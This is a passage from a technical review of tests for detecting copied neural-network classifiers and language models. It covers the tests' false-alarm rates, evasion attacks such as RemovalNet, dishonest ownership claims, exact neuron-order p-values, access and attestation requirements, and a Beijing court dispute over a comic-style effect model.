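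The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the formula, because nobody can measure ε, m and L for every possible model. Yang and colleagues estimated them from six sample copies and six independent models. When they used nearly worst-case values of m and L, no photograph satisfied both limits. Using the median instead gave 56 usable test inputs. The test held up against adversarial training, even though the sample copies included only other kinds of altered models, such as fine-tuned and distilled ones. They didn't try an attacker who trained specifically against stretched points, which would be a harder case.

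Output tests that don't use boundary points can also detect copies made with adversarial training. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.93 for a correlation-based test on such copies, compared with 0.58 for conferrable examples and 0.36 for IPGuard. An AUC below 0.5 means copies usually matched IPGuard's points less often than independent models did.

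In *FIT-Print* (2025), the owner chooses a string of bits in advance and looks for test inputs on which the victim model's outputs encode it. Attackers without those inputs tried to remove the string by training a copy further. Even when they knew the string, which an owner might have registered publicly, only 14.9% of the bits in the copy's outputs were wrong, too few to prevent verification.

A host sees the test inputs during the test, even if they were kept secret beforehand, and may recognise them and answer them differently from ordinary queries. Hoque, Riya and colleagues found this for image classifiers (*The Fingerprinting Paradox*, 2026), and Nasery, Contente and colleagues found it for language models (*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025).

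### Changing activations and outputs together

Chen and colleagues' only evidence that activations are hard to change was their one attack on the hidden layers. Two years later, *REMOVALNET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) described an attack that changed them with modest effort. The attack trains a stolen classifier to reach the same labels through different hidden activations, while also shifting the decision boundary. The attacker never sees the owner's test inputs.

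Yao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 victim model was a VGG19 network with 90.6% accuracy. One attacker had a small part of the victim's training data. Another had none and used pictures from CINIC-10, a similar public collection. The researchers repeated each attack ten times and applied four published tests, with thresholds taken from independently trained models. The first three rows of the table are distances, where a copy should score low, and the next two are similarities, where it should score high.

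| | Threshold | Copy with half its layers fine-tuned | RemovalNet, some training data | RemovalNet, CINIC-10 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOD (DeepJudge) | 6.49 | 0.01 | 12.62 | 8.42 | 10.72 |
| LAD (DeepJudge) | 2.95 | 0.04 | 5.11 | 5.51 | 4.99 |
| Zest | 75.1 | 0.76 | 115.9 | 101.9 | 90.8 |
| ModelDiff | 0.450 | 0.998 | 0.321 | 0.211 | 0.325 |
| IPGuard | 0.250 | 0.885 | 0.061 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
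| Accuracy | | 88.2% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.7% |

Both versions of the altered copy passed for independent models on every measure and were about as accurate as an independent model. The attack took 1,000 training steps and lowered accuracy by three to four points. Extracting a similarly accurate copy through queries took 6,000 to 8,000 steps. On ImageNet, where the victim model was a much larger network of a different design, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.4%, and both activation distances were again above their thresholds.

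The attack also needs little data. Yao and colleagues report that the attack still worked with 400 substitute photographs for a classifier that detects whether a face is smiling, and with 750 for one that diagnoses skin lesions.

The LAD result is the strongest evidence against the claim that activations are hard to change without losing accuracy, because LAD is one of the on-or-off distances that withstood attack in 2021. Chen and colleagues' attacker lost 12.9 points of accuracy without defeating it, whereas RemovalNet defeated it with about a quarter of that loss. The methods probably explain part of the difference, since RemovalNet searches for other activations that lead to the same answer, while the earlier attack was a variant of ordinary fine-tuning.

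The VGG19 also has about 140 times as many weights as the ResNet-20, which should make it easier to produce the same labels from different internal activations. Chen and colleagues expected spare weights to help a copier change only the outputs, but they seem to help a copier change the activations too.

Making new test inputs does not counter this attack, because the copy was not trained on the old ones. A tester might still find a resemblance in other layers, since RemovalNet directly alters one chosen hidden layer and the outputs. No later study appears to have checked the other layers or re-run DeepJudge's full activation test on such copies.

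Yao and colleagues measured LOD and LAD, which the attack defeated, but not NOD or NAD, which also affect DeepJudge's verdict. When DeepJudge uses only the four activation distances, defeating two is enough to clear the copy, because the other two can only tie the vote. With all six distances, DeepJudge would catch the copy only if the other four all voted for copying. NAD is unlikely to, because LAD is the average of NAD over a layer.

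Nobody measured JSD, and the measurements of RobD are hard to interpret. With one standard attack, RobD was 0.079 for the altered copy and 0.083 for independent models, so it didn't distinguish them. But with DeepFool, an attack that makes very small changes, the independent models classified only 12% of the adversarial examples correctly. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, independent models classified more than 99% correctly when the changes were similarly small. Yao and colleagues probably made separate examples against each model, which would measure how fragile each model is rather than whether it shares the victim model's weaknesses. DeepJudge's own version of RobD may therefore still work against RemovalNet.

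The attack also came close to failing in some cases. When the attacker used substitute data against the smiling-face classifier, both of Zest's distances stayed below their thresholds (21.6 against 23.9, and 0.10 against 0.20), so Zest would have identified the copy. The copy evaded the other four measures, and Yao and colleagues count all ten runs as successful evasions. On a classifier that identifies gender, again with substitute data, LOD averaged 5.13 against a threshold of 5.14, so some of the ten copies must have fallen below the threshold.

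### When the attacker has to guess the inputs

RemovalNet's changes carried over to inputs that the attacker had never seen, but the attacker's changes in the most recent experiment of this kind, from October 2026, did not. Tang and colleagues attacked TrFP, their own activation test for language models, which compares how far each layer moves the activations. The attacker knew the whole method but had to guess the owner's 200 test texts, and used 200 questions about common misconceptions. The owner's texts came from a collection of toxic statements.

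The attacker trained two models, Falcon3-7b and Qwen3-1.7b, for 1,000 steps to do their normal task while scoring as low as possible on TrFP. Similarity to the original fell quickly towards −1, the lowest possible value, on the attacker's own texts, but it stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout training on the owner's texts. Making the attack stronger lowered similarity on the owner's texts only a little further and increasingly damaged model performance.

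TrFP therefore relied on secret inputs to protect the owner. An attacker with the leaked texts would easily have avoided detection under the normal rule, although a score near −1 would look strange, since unrelated models averaged about 0.25.

The result may not hold against a more thorough attack. The attacker changed the models only through small add-on layers and used 200 texts of a single type. Training all the weights on a larger and more varied collection might produce changes that carry over to the owner's texts, as RemovalNet's changes did to unseen pictures. Tang and colleagues varied the strength of the attack but not the attacker's choice of texts, so we can't tell from their experiment how accurately an attacker would need to guess the owner's texts.

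## How often each test accuses an independent model

A test that wrongly accuses one honest developer in ten is of little use in a dispute, even if it never misses a copy. Few studies of copy detection include enough independent models to rule out an error rate that high.

### What 24 clean results can show

On CIFAR-10, every one of the 24 independent models that Chen and colleagues trained was farther from the victim model than every fine-tuned, retrained or pruned copy. Suppose the test nevertheless flags a share p of all independent models. One such model escapes with probability 1 − p, and 24 of them all escape with probability (1 − p)²⁴. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which 24 clean results would happen only one time in twenty:

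(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

A test with no false alarms on 24 models could therefore still have a false alarm rate of almost 12%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of models. With the 80 independent models that Cao and colleagues used for IPGuard, the bound is 3.7%, and with the 120 used for IrisFP it would be 2.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires 299 models with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires almost 3,000.

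Even these bounds are optimistic. They assume that the independent models are a random sample of those a tester will meet, and that the tester fixed the threshold before seeing them. Chen and colleagues' 24 models all had the victim model's architecture and went through the same training procedure, and the researchers computed the thresholds from those same models. A threshold set well below the scores of a group of models will accuse none of them, so measuring how often it accuses independent models requires models that weren't used to set it.

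Re-tests with other models show how much this matters. *FIT-Print* ran eight tests on 144 independent cases and 8 extracted copies:

| Test | Independent cases flagged | Extracted copies caught |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 39.6% | 100% |
| IPGuard | 30.6% | 50% |
| Zest | 7.6% | 25% |
| MetaV | 4.8% | 87.5% |
| ModelDiff | 4.0% | 50% |
| ModelGiF (white-box, compares gradients) | 0% | 100% |
| FIT-ModelDiff | 0% | 100% |
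| FIT-LIME | 0% | 100% |

In IPGuard's own 2021 study, there was a wide gap between its scores for copies and its scores for all 80 independent models. SAC, which had done best on extracted copies in Godinot and colleagues' comparison, detected every extracted copy here too, but it also wrongly flagged two in five independent cases. For dog-breed classifiers, its average distance was 0.079 for copies and 0.080 for independent models, so no threshold could have helped much.

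The zeros in the last three rows need the same caution as Chen and colleagues' result. The bound would be 2.1% if the 144 cases came from separate models, but they come from only 48. Those 48 descend from four source models, and each was compared with the three it did not descend from. If one source model happened to resemble another, a dozen cases could all produce false accusations.

### DeepJudge's margin for error

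DeepJudge sets each threshold by multiplying a lower bound by a factor, 0.9 for output distances and 0.6 for activation distances. Without this factor, the rule would accuse too many independent models to be usable. For the robustness distance on CIFAR-10, the lower bound is only 0.6 standard deviations below the average for independent models trained on the same data. If the distances follow a bell curve, about a quarter of those models would fall below it. The factor of 0.9 moves the threshold to five standard deviations below the average, and a smaller factor would make accusations even rarer.

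Independent models vary more in their activations, so the factor of 0.6 is less strict than it looks next to 0.9. On Speech Commands, the neuron activation distance (NAD) of independent models with the same training data averaged 39.6, with a standard deviation of 9.7. The threshold of 19.8 is only two standard deviations lower, which would flag about 2% of such models if the distances followed a bell curve. With only twelve models, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. The true value could plausibly be 1.7 times as large, which would raise the share flagged to nearly 12%. NAD separated copies more widely than any other distance on that dataset, so a large ratio between two averages doesn't guarantee a low false alarm rate.

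DeepJudge guards against such errors by voting. When it uses all six distances, at least four must flag a model for it to be accused. How much this helps depends on how often the distances err on the same models. Suppose each distance wrongly flags 5% of independent models. If the errors were unrelated, four or more would coincide for about one model in 12,000. If they always coincided, the vote would accuse one model in 20, the same as a single distance.

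These errors are likely to coincide often. The four activation distances all summarise the same two sets of activations. The two output distances use the same adversarial examples, so a model that those examples happen to fool will probably look close on both. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with adaptive attackers, the two output distances always crossed their thresholds together, and so did the two raw activation distances. Those models were altered copies, so the pattern is only suggestive for independent models. An owner can estimate the vote's error rate more reliably by running the whole vote on fresh independent models than by multiplying the error rates of its parts.

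### Innocent models that look like copies

The choice of comparison models matters as much as their number. If the threshold is based on models that differ greatly from the victim model, it will be too easy to accuse an independent model that closely resembles the victim.

Shared training data is the most obvious reason an independent model might resemble the victim model. Chen and colleagues trained some independent models on the victim's training data and others on the other half of the same dataset. The first group was hardly closer to the victim than the second, and was slightly farther away by robustness distance on MNIST. But two random halves of a dataset are very similar, so both groups are reasonable stand-ins for a competitor with similar data. Szyller and colleagues found that dataset inference is far more sensitive to this kind of similarity.

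Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that language models trained independently on similar data can behave more like each other than a derivative behaves like its source. When that happens, any threshold on output similarity that flags the derivative also flags the independent models.

Their own test looks for a trace of the order in which the owner's model was trained on its texts, which similar data alone can't produce. Language models tend to retain recent training texts better than early ones, so the tester checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the later texts. If the owner shuffled the texts at random, an unrelated model would show such a trend only by luck, and the chance of that is known exactly. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two models with 6.9 billion weights from Pythia,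 a family of openly published language models. Both had the same training collection, except that one version had duplicates removed. The trend was clear in the model whose training order was tested and close to zero in the other, which was trained independently. Over 40 fine-tuned models from the Pythia and OLMo families gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. Image classifiers usually go through their training pictures many times, in a new order each time, so the trace would probably be fainter in them.

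Activation tests have a more serious problem when independent models start from the same public model. Each of Chen and colleagues' independent models started from its own random weights, but two companies may each fine-tune the same public ImageNet network, much as the developers in Huang and colleagues' study started from the same language model.

A rough estimate from Chen and colleagues' figures suggests that DeepJudge's neuron output distance (NOD) test would wrongly flag a model fine-tuned independently from the same public base as the victim model. Fine-tuning all layers moved their CIFAR-10 copies an average of 0.15 from the victim in NOD. If two companies' models had each moved that far from a common base, they would be at most 0.30 apart on the same inputs, well below the threshold of 1.79. Even if each had moved 0.85, as far as the copies that learned to read house numbers, the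 distance would be at most 1.70, and the result would still count as a vote for copying. An owner whose model has a public base therefore needs comparison models fine-tuned from that base. Including them would require a much lower threshold, and nobody has measured how many real copies DeepJudge would then catch.

### An accuser who chooses the inputs

The discussion so far has assumed an honest accuser. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a dishonest one, who wants to win a claim against a model that is not a copy. The usual safeguard is to make owners register their model and test inputs, with a timestamp, before any dispute. The dishonest accuser follows this rule and registers a claim before the suspect model exists, using inputs on which almost any model for the task will give the same wrong answer.

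Adversarial examples often transfer between unrelated models, so some inputs fool both the accuser's model and independent ones. To find them, the accuser can search for conferrable examples as Lukas and colleagues do, but without excluding those that fool independent models.

Liu and colleagues tried this against six schemes. Four were watermarks: Adi and colleagues' abstract images, EWE, a "blind" watermark, and DAWN, which alters a few of a service's answers. The other two were conferrable examples and dataset inference. The researchers used three thresholds. The most lenient towards accusers was the highest match rate among independent models, the strictest was the lowest match rate among copies, and a mixed threshold averaged across both kinds of model. The table gives percentages for a CIFAR-10 suspect whose architecture and training pictures both differed from the accuser's, and for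 Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-recognition service. The dataset inference figures are scaled effect sizes, not match rates.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10: mixed threshold | CIFAR-10: strictest | CIFAR-10: false claim | Rekognition: mixed threshold | Rekognition: strictest | Rekognition: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 | 42.4 | 59.0 | 68.4 |
| EWE | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 68.0 |
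| Blind watermark | 61.5 | 100 | 94.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| DAWN | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 26.0 | 45.0 | 68.0 |
| Conferrable examples | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 | 28.5 | 36.0 | 68.4 |
| Dataset inference | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 99.9 |

The false claims exceeded the mixed threshold every time. Liu and colleagues write that only the blind watermark withstood them at the strictest threshold, but their figures show that DAWN did too in this CIFAR-10 setting. Dataset inference flagged independent models as copies even when nobody tried to cheat. Its strictest threshold on CIFAR-10 is lower than the mixed one because an honestly tested independent model scored as high as 90, while a real copy scored 72.8.

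A suspect model was easier to frame when it resembled the accuser's model. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, the match rate was 72.6% when the two models shared neither architecture nor data, 84.6% when they shared data, and 93.7% when they shared an architecture. These figures are for inputs chosen to transfer, but they suggest that an honest owner's test is also most likely to falsely accuse models with the same architecture.

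The fraud took little computing time. For CIFAR-10, the accuser trained ten extra models at 18 minutes each on one graphics processor, then spent about 14 minutes preparing the inputs. An accuser whose own classifier had only 75% accuracy could still beat every mixed threshold against a suspect with 86.3%. However, the accuser needed data similar to the suspect's training data, which may protect models trained on rare or private collections.

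An honest developer can reduce the risk by training the model to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy by three percentage points and made training take much longer. A match rate of 32.5% is below the mixed threshold for conferrable examples but still above the 29% for Adi and colleagues' watermark.

It makes more sense to put the burden on whoever judges the dispute. The judge can train several independent models and run the accuser's inputs on them. If the test also flags these models as copies, the inputs are worthless as evidence. Alternatively, the judge can generate the inputs from the accuser's registered model, which for fingerprints is necessary only when a dispute arises. An accuser might still copy the judge's models through queries and tailor the inputs so that the test clears those models, so the judge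 has to limit how many claims each accuser can bring. Without timestamps, the accuser can tailor the inputs to the suspect model alone, so that the test flags it but not the judge's models. Having the judge generate the evidence doesn't help with dataset inference, because the accuser can manipulate the training data itself.

None of the six schemes compares activations. DeepJudge's robustness distance seems at least as vulnerable as they are, because it counts only whether the suspect model is wrong, so inputs that fool every model would bring it close to zero. An accuser might also shrink the activation distances by finding inputs that barely activate most neurons in any network. A judge could prevent this by checking that each input pushes the neuron it was made to activate in the victim model past the required level.

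### A signature chosen in advance

*FIT-Print* extends the attack to tests that don't rely on misclassification, and proposes a defence. The dishonest accuser registers unusually easy pictures, which every competent model classifies correctly and with great confidence. For flower classifiers, this reduced an independent model's average distance under ModelDiff from 0.114 to 0.083, below the 0.092 for real copies. The evidence against Zest is weaker, because the independent model's distance fell from 0.161 to 0.098 but stayed above the 0.072 average for real copies. A well-placed threshold might still have cleared the independent model.

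The paper argues that such fraud is easy because these tests accept any inputs on which two models agree. FIT-Print is meant to prevent this by having the owner register a preset string of 256 bits, such as a small logo, along with the test inputs. A suspect model counts as a copy only if its outputs reproduce enough of the bits. One version, FIT-ModelDiff, derives each bit from how much the output changes when a picture is altered, while another, FIT-LIME, derives the bits from how much each region of a picture matters to the model's certainty.

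The threshold comes from a calculation about chance, not from a sample of independent models. If an unrelated model produced each bit like the toss of a fair coin, the probability of at most w wrong bits out of k would be

Σ C(k, d) / 2ᵏ, summed over d from 0 to w,

where C(k, d) is the number of ways to choose which d bits are wrong. With 256 bits, this stays below one in a billion up to w = 80, so the test accuses a model when no more than about 31% of its bits are wrong. An unrelated model should get about 128 wrong.

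When the tester saw only labels, independent models got an average of 36.9% of the bits wrong under FIT-ModelDiff and 39.9% under FIT-LIME. If the bits behaved like fair, separate coin tosses, the average would be 50%, and few models would be more than six points away from it. No independent model fell below the threshold, but the gap was far smaller than calculated, and the one-in-a-billion figure clearly doesn't apply. When the tester saw full outputs, the averages were at or above 50%.

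The formula also assumes random test inputs, but a dishonest accuser would choose them. One experiment simulated this by optimising the inputs on several independent models so that the logo would appear in others too. The error rates of other independent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. This makes sense, because pushing many unrelated models towards one specific pattern is harder than finding pictures that are easy for all of them to classify. The paper does not prove that a better attack would fail, and its procedure depends on a trusted registry that does not yet exist.

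### Exact p-values from the order of neurons

With access to the weights or activations, a tester can calculate a false alarm rate without any comparison models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, start from the fact that neuron order is arbitrary. Every neuron in a layer gets its initial random weights in the same way, and standard training methods treat all positions alike. A network that ended up with neurons in the order A, B, C was just as likely to end up with C, A, B.

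The tester shuffles the victim model's neurons 99 times, adjusting the next layer each time so that the outputs stay the same, and measures how similar the original and each shuffled version are to the suspect model. If the suspect is unrelated, the original order is no more likely than any shuffled order to match it best, so it ranks first out of 100 with a probability of exactly 1%. Ranking first therefore gives a p-value of 0.01. This 1% probability holds regardless of what data the two models learned from or how the developer trained the suspect.

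Reaching much smaller p-values in this way would take a vast number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also have a shortcut. They match each neuron in one model to the most similar neuron in the other, using either weights or activations, and compute the rank correlation between the matched positions:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of neurons and dᵢ is how far apart neuron i and its match are in the order. If four neurons match positions 1, 2, 4 and 3, r is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For unrelated models every matching is equally likely, so the distribution of r is known and gives a p-value directly. The tester then combines the p-values from all the layers.

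Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 language models with the same architecture. For the 69 related pairs, the p-values were too small for a computer to store as ordinary numbers (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸), while those for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Comparing outputs did not separate the two groups. By that measure, Llama-2-7B was closer to the original Llama-7B, which Zhu and colleagues count as independent, than to its own derivative CodeLlama-7B. They also trained two OLMo models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. The activation test gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.48 at four points during training, so it did not wrongly flag the two models as related.

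This exactness depends on the suspect model still having its neurons in their inherited order. Reordering them hides a copy, but it can't make an independent model look like one. A dishonest accuser who has seen the suspect's weights could instead rearrange the supposed victim model's neurons to line up with the suspect's, so the victim model's owner has to register its weights beforehand.

The robust variant allows for reordered neurons. Each neuron in the relevant layers of these language models computes two values and multiplies them. The tester matches neurons once by the first value and again by the second, then checks whether the two matchings agree. They should agree in a copy, because reordering the neurons moves both values together. The variant still identified a Llama-2 derivative after Zhu and colleagues retrained any one of its 32 feed-forward layers from scratch, and it works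 across different architectures.

This test has no proven false-positive rate. Two independent networks may have learned some similar neurons, in which case both matchings could pair them up and agree even though neither network was copied. On the 141 unrelated pairs, the results looked like proper p-values, but 141 pairs are too few to confirm an error rate much below 2%, let alone one in a million. One of the four checks on the OLMo twins gave a p-value of 0.027, which a tester using the usual 5% level would have counted as evidence of copying. One such result in four is not very surprising, but it is a reason to require a much smaller p-value before accusing anyone.

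Zhu and colleagues tested only language models, but the exact method should also work on many classifiers. The filters of a ResNet-20 also start from interchangeable random weights, and reordering the filters in the first layer of each of its nine blocks doesn't affect the skip connections. An extended version of the theorem covers classifiers trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Because the layers have only 16 to 64 filters, a tester could run thousands of real shuffles instead of relying on the shortcut. The method works with any similarity measure that depends on neuron order, including DeepJudge's four activation distances, so an owner could replace the factor of 0.6 and the 24 comparison models with an exact p-value. It wouldn't help with output distances or CKA, because shuffling the neurons doesn't change them.

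The p-value measures the evidence that two models do not have separate random starts, which is narrower than whether one developer copied another. An extracted copy has its own random start, so the test counts it as independent. The test also doesn't distinguish a shared public base or random seed from direct copying, so an owner whose model has a public base would still have to show that the suspect model inherited something from the owner's own training.

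## What access each test needs and who can get it

A tester needs the suspect model's weights or activations to calculate an exact p-value from neuron order. An owner who suspects copying usually has only a customer account, which gives access to neither. The operator of the suspect model decides how much each answer reveals and how many queries a customer may send.

### What the tester and the accuser must have

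Some output tests need more than a thousand times as many queries as others. At the low end, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, used about 100 unaltered photographs and looked only at the top label for each. They altered 35 public ImageNet classifiers in various ways, giving 1,081 models in all. With 100 photographs, 70 of which the victim model misclassified, they detected 91.1% of the models derived from it, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Their test records only whether each label is correct, because comparing every pair of a thousand classes would take far more queries. This version therefore works only if the two models use the same classes.

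Zest, which Jia, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Zest of LIME*, is among the tests that need the most queries. The tester hides different parts of each reference picture, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Together, the weights of these linear models describe the classifier. Godinot and colleagues give a range of 1,000 to 128,000 queries. *Bad Citrus* (2022) computed Zest distances with 128, 64 and 32 reference pictures to save queries. If each picture has 1,000 variations, 128 pictures would take 128,000 queries, which matches the top of that range.

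| Test | What the suspect model must provide | Same architecture? | Queries | What the accuser needs besides the victim model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | labels | no | 100 | training photographs, independent models |
| Conferrable examples | labels | no | one per stored example | 18 sample copies, 18 independent models |
| DeepJudge, RobD | labels | no | one per adversarial example | test photographs, independent models |
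| Shared mistakes | labels | no | about 100 | photographs the victim model misclassifies, independent models |
| FBI | labels | no | about 100 | labelled photographs, independent models |
| IrisFP | labels | no | 200 | nine sample copies, nine independent models |
| Dataset inference, Blind Walk | labels | no | up to 30,000 for 100 pictures | private training data, similar public data |
| DeepJudge, JSD | probabilities | no | one per adversarial example | test photographs, independent models |
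| SAC | probabilities | no | about 100 | misclassified training photographs, independent models |
| ModelDiff | full outputs | no | 100 in re-tests | ordinary photographs, unrelated models |
| Zest | predictions for each variation | no | 1,000 to 128,000 | reference pictures, unrelated models |
| Dataset inference, MinGD | gradients | no | ten or more private pictures, many steps each | private training data, similar public data |
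| DeepJudge, activation distances | activations | yes | one input per tested neuron | training data, independent models of the same architecture |
| CKA | activations | no | 200 inputs in one re-test | ordinary inputs, independent models |
| Neuron-order test | weights or activations | yes, for the exact version | none if the tester has the weights | no comparison models |

The requirements in the last column can be harder to meet. An owner whose classifier took a month to train can't easily train 18 more, and downloaded models may differ too much from the victim model to give a fair threshold. The owner also has to disclose its own work. Chen and colleagues assume that the owner will hand over the victim model, its training and test data, and the training details if necessary.

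### When the interface reveals less

An owner can't run JSD, SAC or ModelDiff in their usual form on a service that returns only labels. The owner could treat each label as a probability of 1, but JSD would then equal 0.693 times the share of inputs that the two models label differently, and the owner would have to measure the threshold again. The first seven tests in the table need only labels.

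Seeing more labels per query doesn't necessarily help the tester. When Maho and colleagues used the top five classes instead of the top one, detection with 100 queries fell from 91.1% to 88.2%. With five classes, their test had to estimate 36 frequencies instead of four from the same 100 answers.

Rounded probabilities are a smaller problem. Rounding to two decimal places shifts a probability by at most 0.005, while on CIFAR-10 the average JSD was 0.197 for retrained copies and 0.603 for independent models. Rounding matters more when the photographs are easy to classify, because both models may then return 1.00 for the same class.

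An operator can also weaken adversarial examples by compressing each picture or reducing the number of colours before classifying it. In randomized smoothing, the operator adds random noise to several copies of the picture and returns the most common label. Maho and colleagues found models altered this way the hardest to detect, but their method's detection rate was at least 85% for every kind of alteration. IPGuard, which they re-implemented with a faster search, detected 66.9% of the altered models overall with 100 queries. However, none of the models in this experiment were extracted copies.

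Random changes to a service's answers hide a copy only if there are many of them. If the service replaced one label in twenty with a random wrong one, the lowest matching rate among the copies in IPGuard's 2021 tests would fall from 71% to about 68%, still far above the 9% of the closest independent model. Customers would also get more wrong answers. An operator who recognises the test inputs can avoid this by falsifying only the answers to those inputs.

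Query limits affect some tests much more than others. Maho and colleagues detected 55.0% of altered models with 20 queries, 83.4% with 50 and 98.7% with 500. Godinot and colleagues found that most tests stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries. With a limit of 100 queries a day, an owner could finish a 100-query test in a day, but Blind Walk could take 300 days and the largest version of Zest three and a half years.

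Differences in serving hardware matter least. Two chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which changes the last digits of a logit. The label changes only if two classes are almost exactly tied. Maho and colleagues tested an older method whose inputs are designed to react to any change in a model's weights. With 20 such inputs, it failed to distinguish models running at half the usual numerical precision from the originals in at least 97% of cases. Most differences between chips are smaller than those caused by halving the precision. An owner who uses boundary points can allow for chip differences by choosing a slightly larger margin.

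### Getting inside the suspect model

White-box access is easy when the operator has published the weights. It may also be possible when the model runs on customers' devices, because the app then contains the model files, as with the Android models that Li and colleagues collected. For a model that runs only on the operator's servers, the owner needs the operator's consent or a court order.

An innocent operator has good reasons to refuse to share its model's weights, because they may be its most valuable secret and the accuser is often a competitor. Both sides can reduce this problem by giving their models to a neutral examiner, who runs the test and reports only the distances. The operator could reveal less by running the test inputs itself and sending back the activations, but nobody could then be sure that the activations came from the right model.

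Dong, Li and colleagues, in *RAI2* (2023), consider direct inspection unrealistic because comparing large models directly is inefficient, owners worry about leaks, and an accused party may refuse or hand over a fake model. Their examiner therefore only queries the suspect model, about a thousand times, and reads its confidence scores. The examiner uses them to estimate how much of the owner's training data the suspect model was trained on and whether its responses to random noise resemble those of the owner's model. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the noise comparison identified fine-tuned models with 99.75% accuracy.

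The objection about size is weak for small image classifiers such as ResNet-20. The objection about fake models is more serious.

### Checking that the inspected model is the one in service

An operator with a stolen model could train a decoy from scratch on the stolen model's answers and give the decoy to the examiner. The decoy would behave much like the live service, but an activation test would probably fail to identify it as a copy, as with any extracted copy.

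The examiner can guard against a decoy by sending photographs to the live service through ordinary customer accounts and running the inspected model on the same photographs. If the decoy and the real model agree on 95% of photographs, they will agree on all of 100 random ones only 0.6% of the time. The examiner would need fewer photographs if the service returned full probabilities, since an imitation rarely reproduces them to several decimal places. The check is even quicker when the examiner knows which other models the service might be running. Maho and colleagues chose photographs on which known versions of a model disagree, and needed at most two to tell an original from its altered versions. They failed only for five of the 35 classifiers, when the alteration was pruning the last layer.

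This check applies only to the system as it was when the examiner tested it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that operators routinely change a hosted system without changing its public name. They collected 69,600 observations of an identifier that OpenAI attaches to its answers to show which configuration produced them. Over two months, none of the six model names they followed kept a stable configuration, even those that included a fixed date. A small classifier may change less often than these language models, but an examiner still can't tell from its name whether it has changed.

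A cryptographic commitment can later show which model an operator had at a given time. The operator combines the weights with a random number, computes a short code from them, and gives only the code to a third party. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and the operator can't later produce different weights that fit it. In Dong and colleagues' scheme, the owner commits in advance to a sample of training data, the victim model's answers to it and the other material needed for the comparison, then reveals them when a dispute begins. If both sides have registered, whoever registered first counts as the owner. An employee who copies a model and registers it first would therefore win, so the owner has to register before anyone has a chance to steal it. The security proof also assumes that independently made models always have zero similarity under the scheme's measure, which may not be true of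 real models.

A commitment shows which weights someone registered, but not which weights are producing a service's answers. Attestation can show this. A protected part of the server's processor computes and signs a code for the software and weights loaded on the machine, and the examiner compares it with the inspected model's code. This requires suitable hardware, the operator's cooperation and trust in the chip's manufacturer. It also covers only the machines that take part, so an operator could send most customers to other machines. Ristea and Mavroudis propose combining attestation with external tests of the service's behaviour, which don't depend on the operator. However, an operator who can guess those tests could tune a replacement model to pass them.

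A zero-knowledge proof would show that a particular answer came from the committed weights without revealing them. Producing one takes far more computation than making the prediction, so it is more realistic for an operator to prove a small sample of answers than all of them. The examiner would have to pick the sample after the service has answered.

### A dispute over a comic-style effect

A Beijing case shows how a court can compare two models, although neither was a classifier. In June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, added an effect that turns people in photographs and videos into comic characters. Seven weeks later, the B612 app launched a similar effect. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court ruled on appeal on 31 March 2025 that B612's operator, Yiruike, had violated Douyin's rights under unfair-competition law, though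 copyright law did not protect Douyin's model.

*科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook of technology disputes from the Beijing Communist Party committee's office for law-based governance, gives a more detailed account without naming the companies. Technical experts compared the outputs and the models. The comic faces had much the same style, details and flaws, and the models' structures, convolutional-layer data, resolutions and activation functions were nearly identical. Yiruike replied that another company had developed its effect independently, but it produced no valid records of the development, training or tuning. The court relied on the lack of records, the match between the models and Yiruike's opportunity to obtain Douyin's model. It awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs. Douyin had sought more than five million.

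The casebook gives no distances or thresholds and mentions no comparison with unrelated models, so the case is not evidence of how accurate the experts' method is. It also doesn't explain how the experts obtained Yiruike's model. The effect works in real time, so it may well run on the phone, in which case the model would have been inside the app.

The ruling may influence other courts. In September 2025, China's Supreme People's Court published a list of typical cases meant to make rulings more consistent, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. The list includes a dispute over AI model weights, probably this one. Withholding evidence may also affect damages. In a Beijing casebook case about copied videos, the court considered the defendant's refusal to hand over traffic and revenue records when it set damages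 at five million yuan.

### Inspection in two stages

An owner with only a customer account could use an output test to justify a request for inspection, and an examiner could then test the activations:

1. Before any dispute, the owner registers a commitment to the victim model, the test inputs and the thresholds.
2. The owner sends 100 to 200 inputs to the suspect service and compares the labels with the victim model's.
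3. If the result passes the threshold, the owner asks a court or an agreed examiner for an inspection. The examiner first repeats the output test on several independent models, in case the owner chose inputs on which any model would match.
4. The operator hands over its model, and the examiner checks it against the live service.
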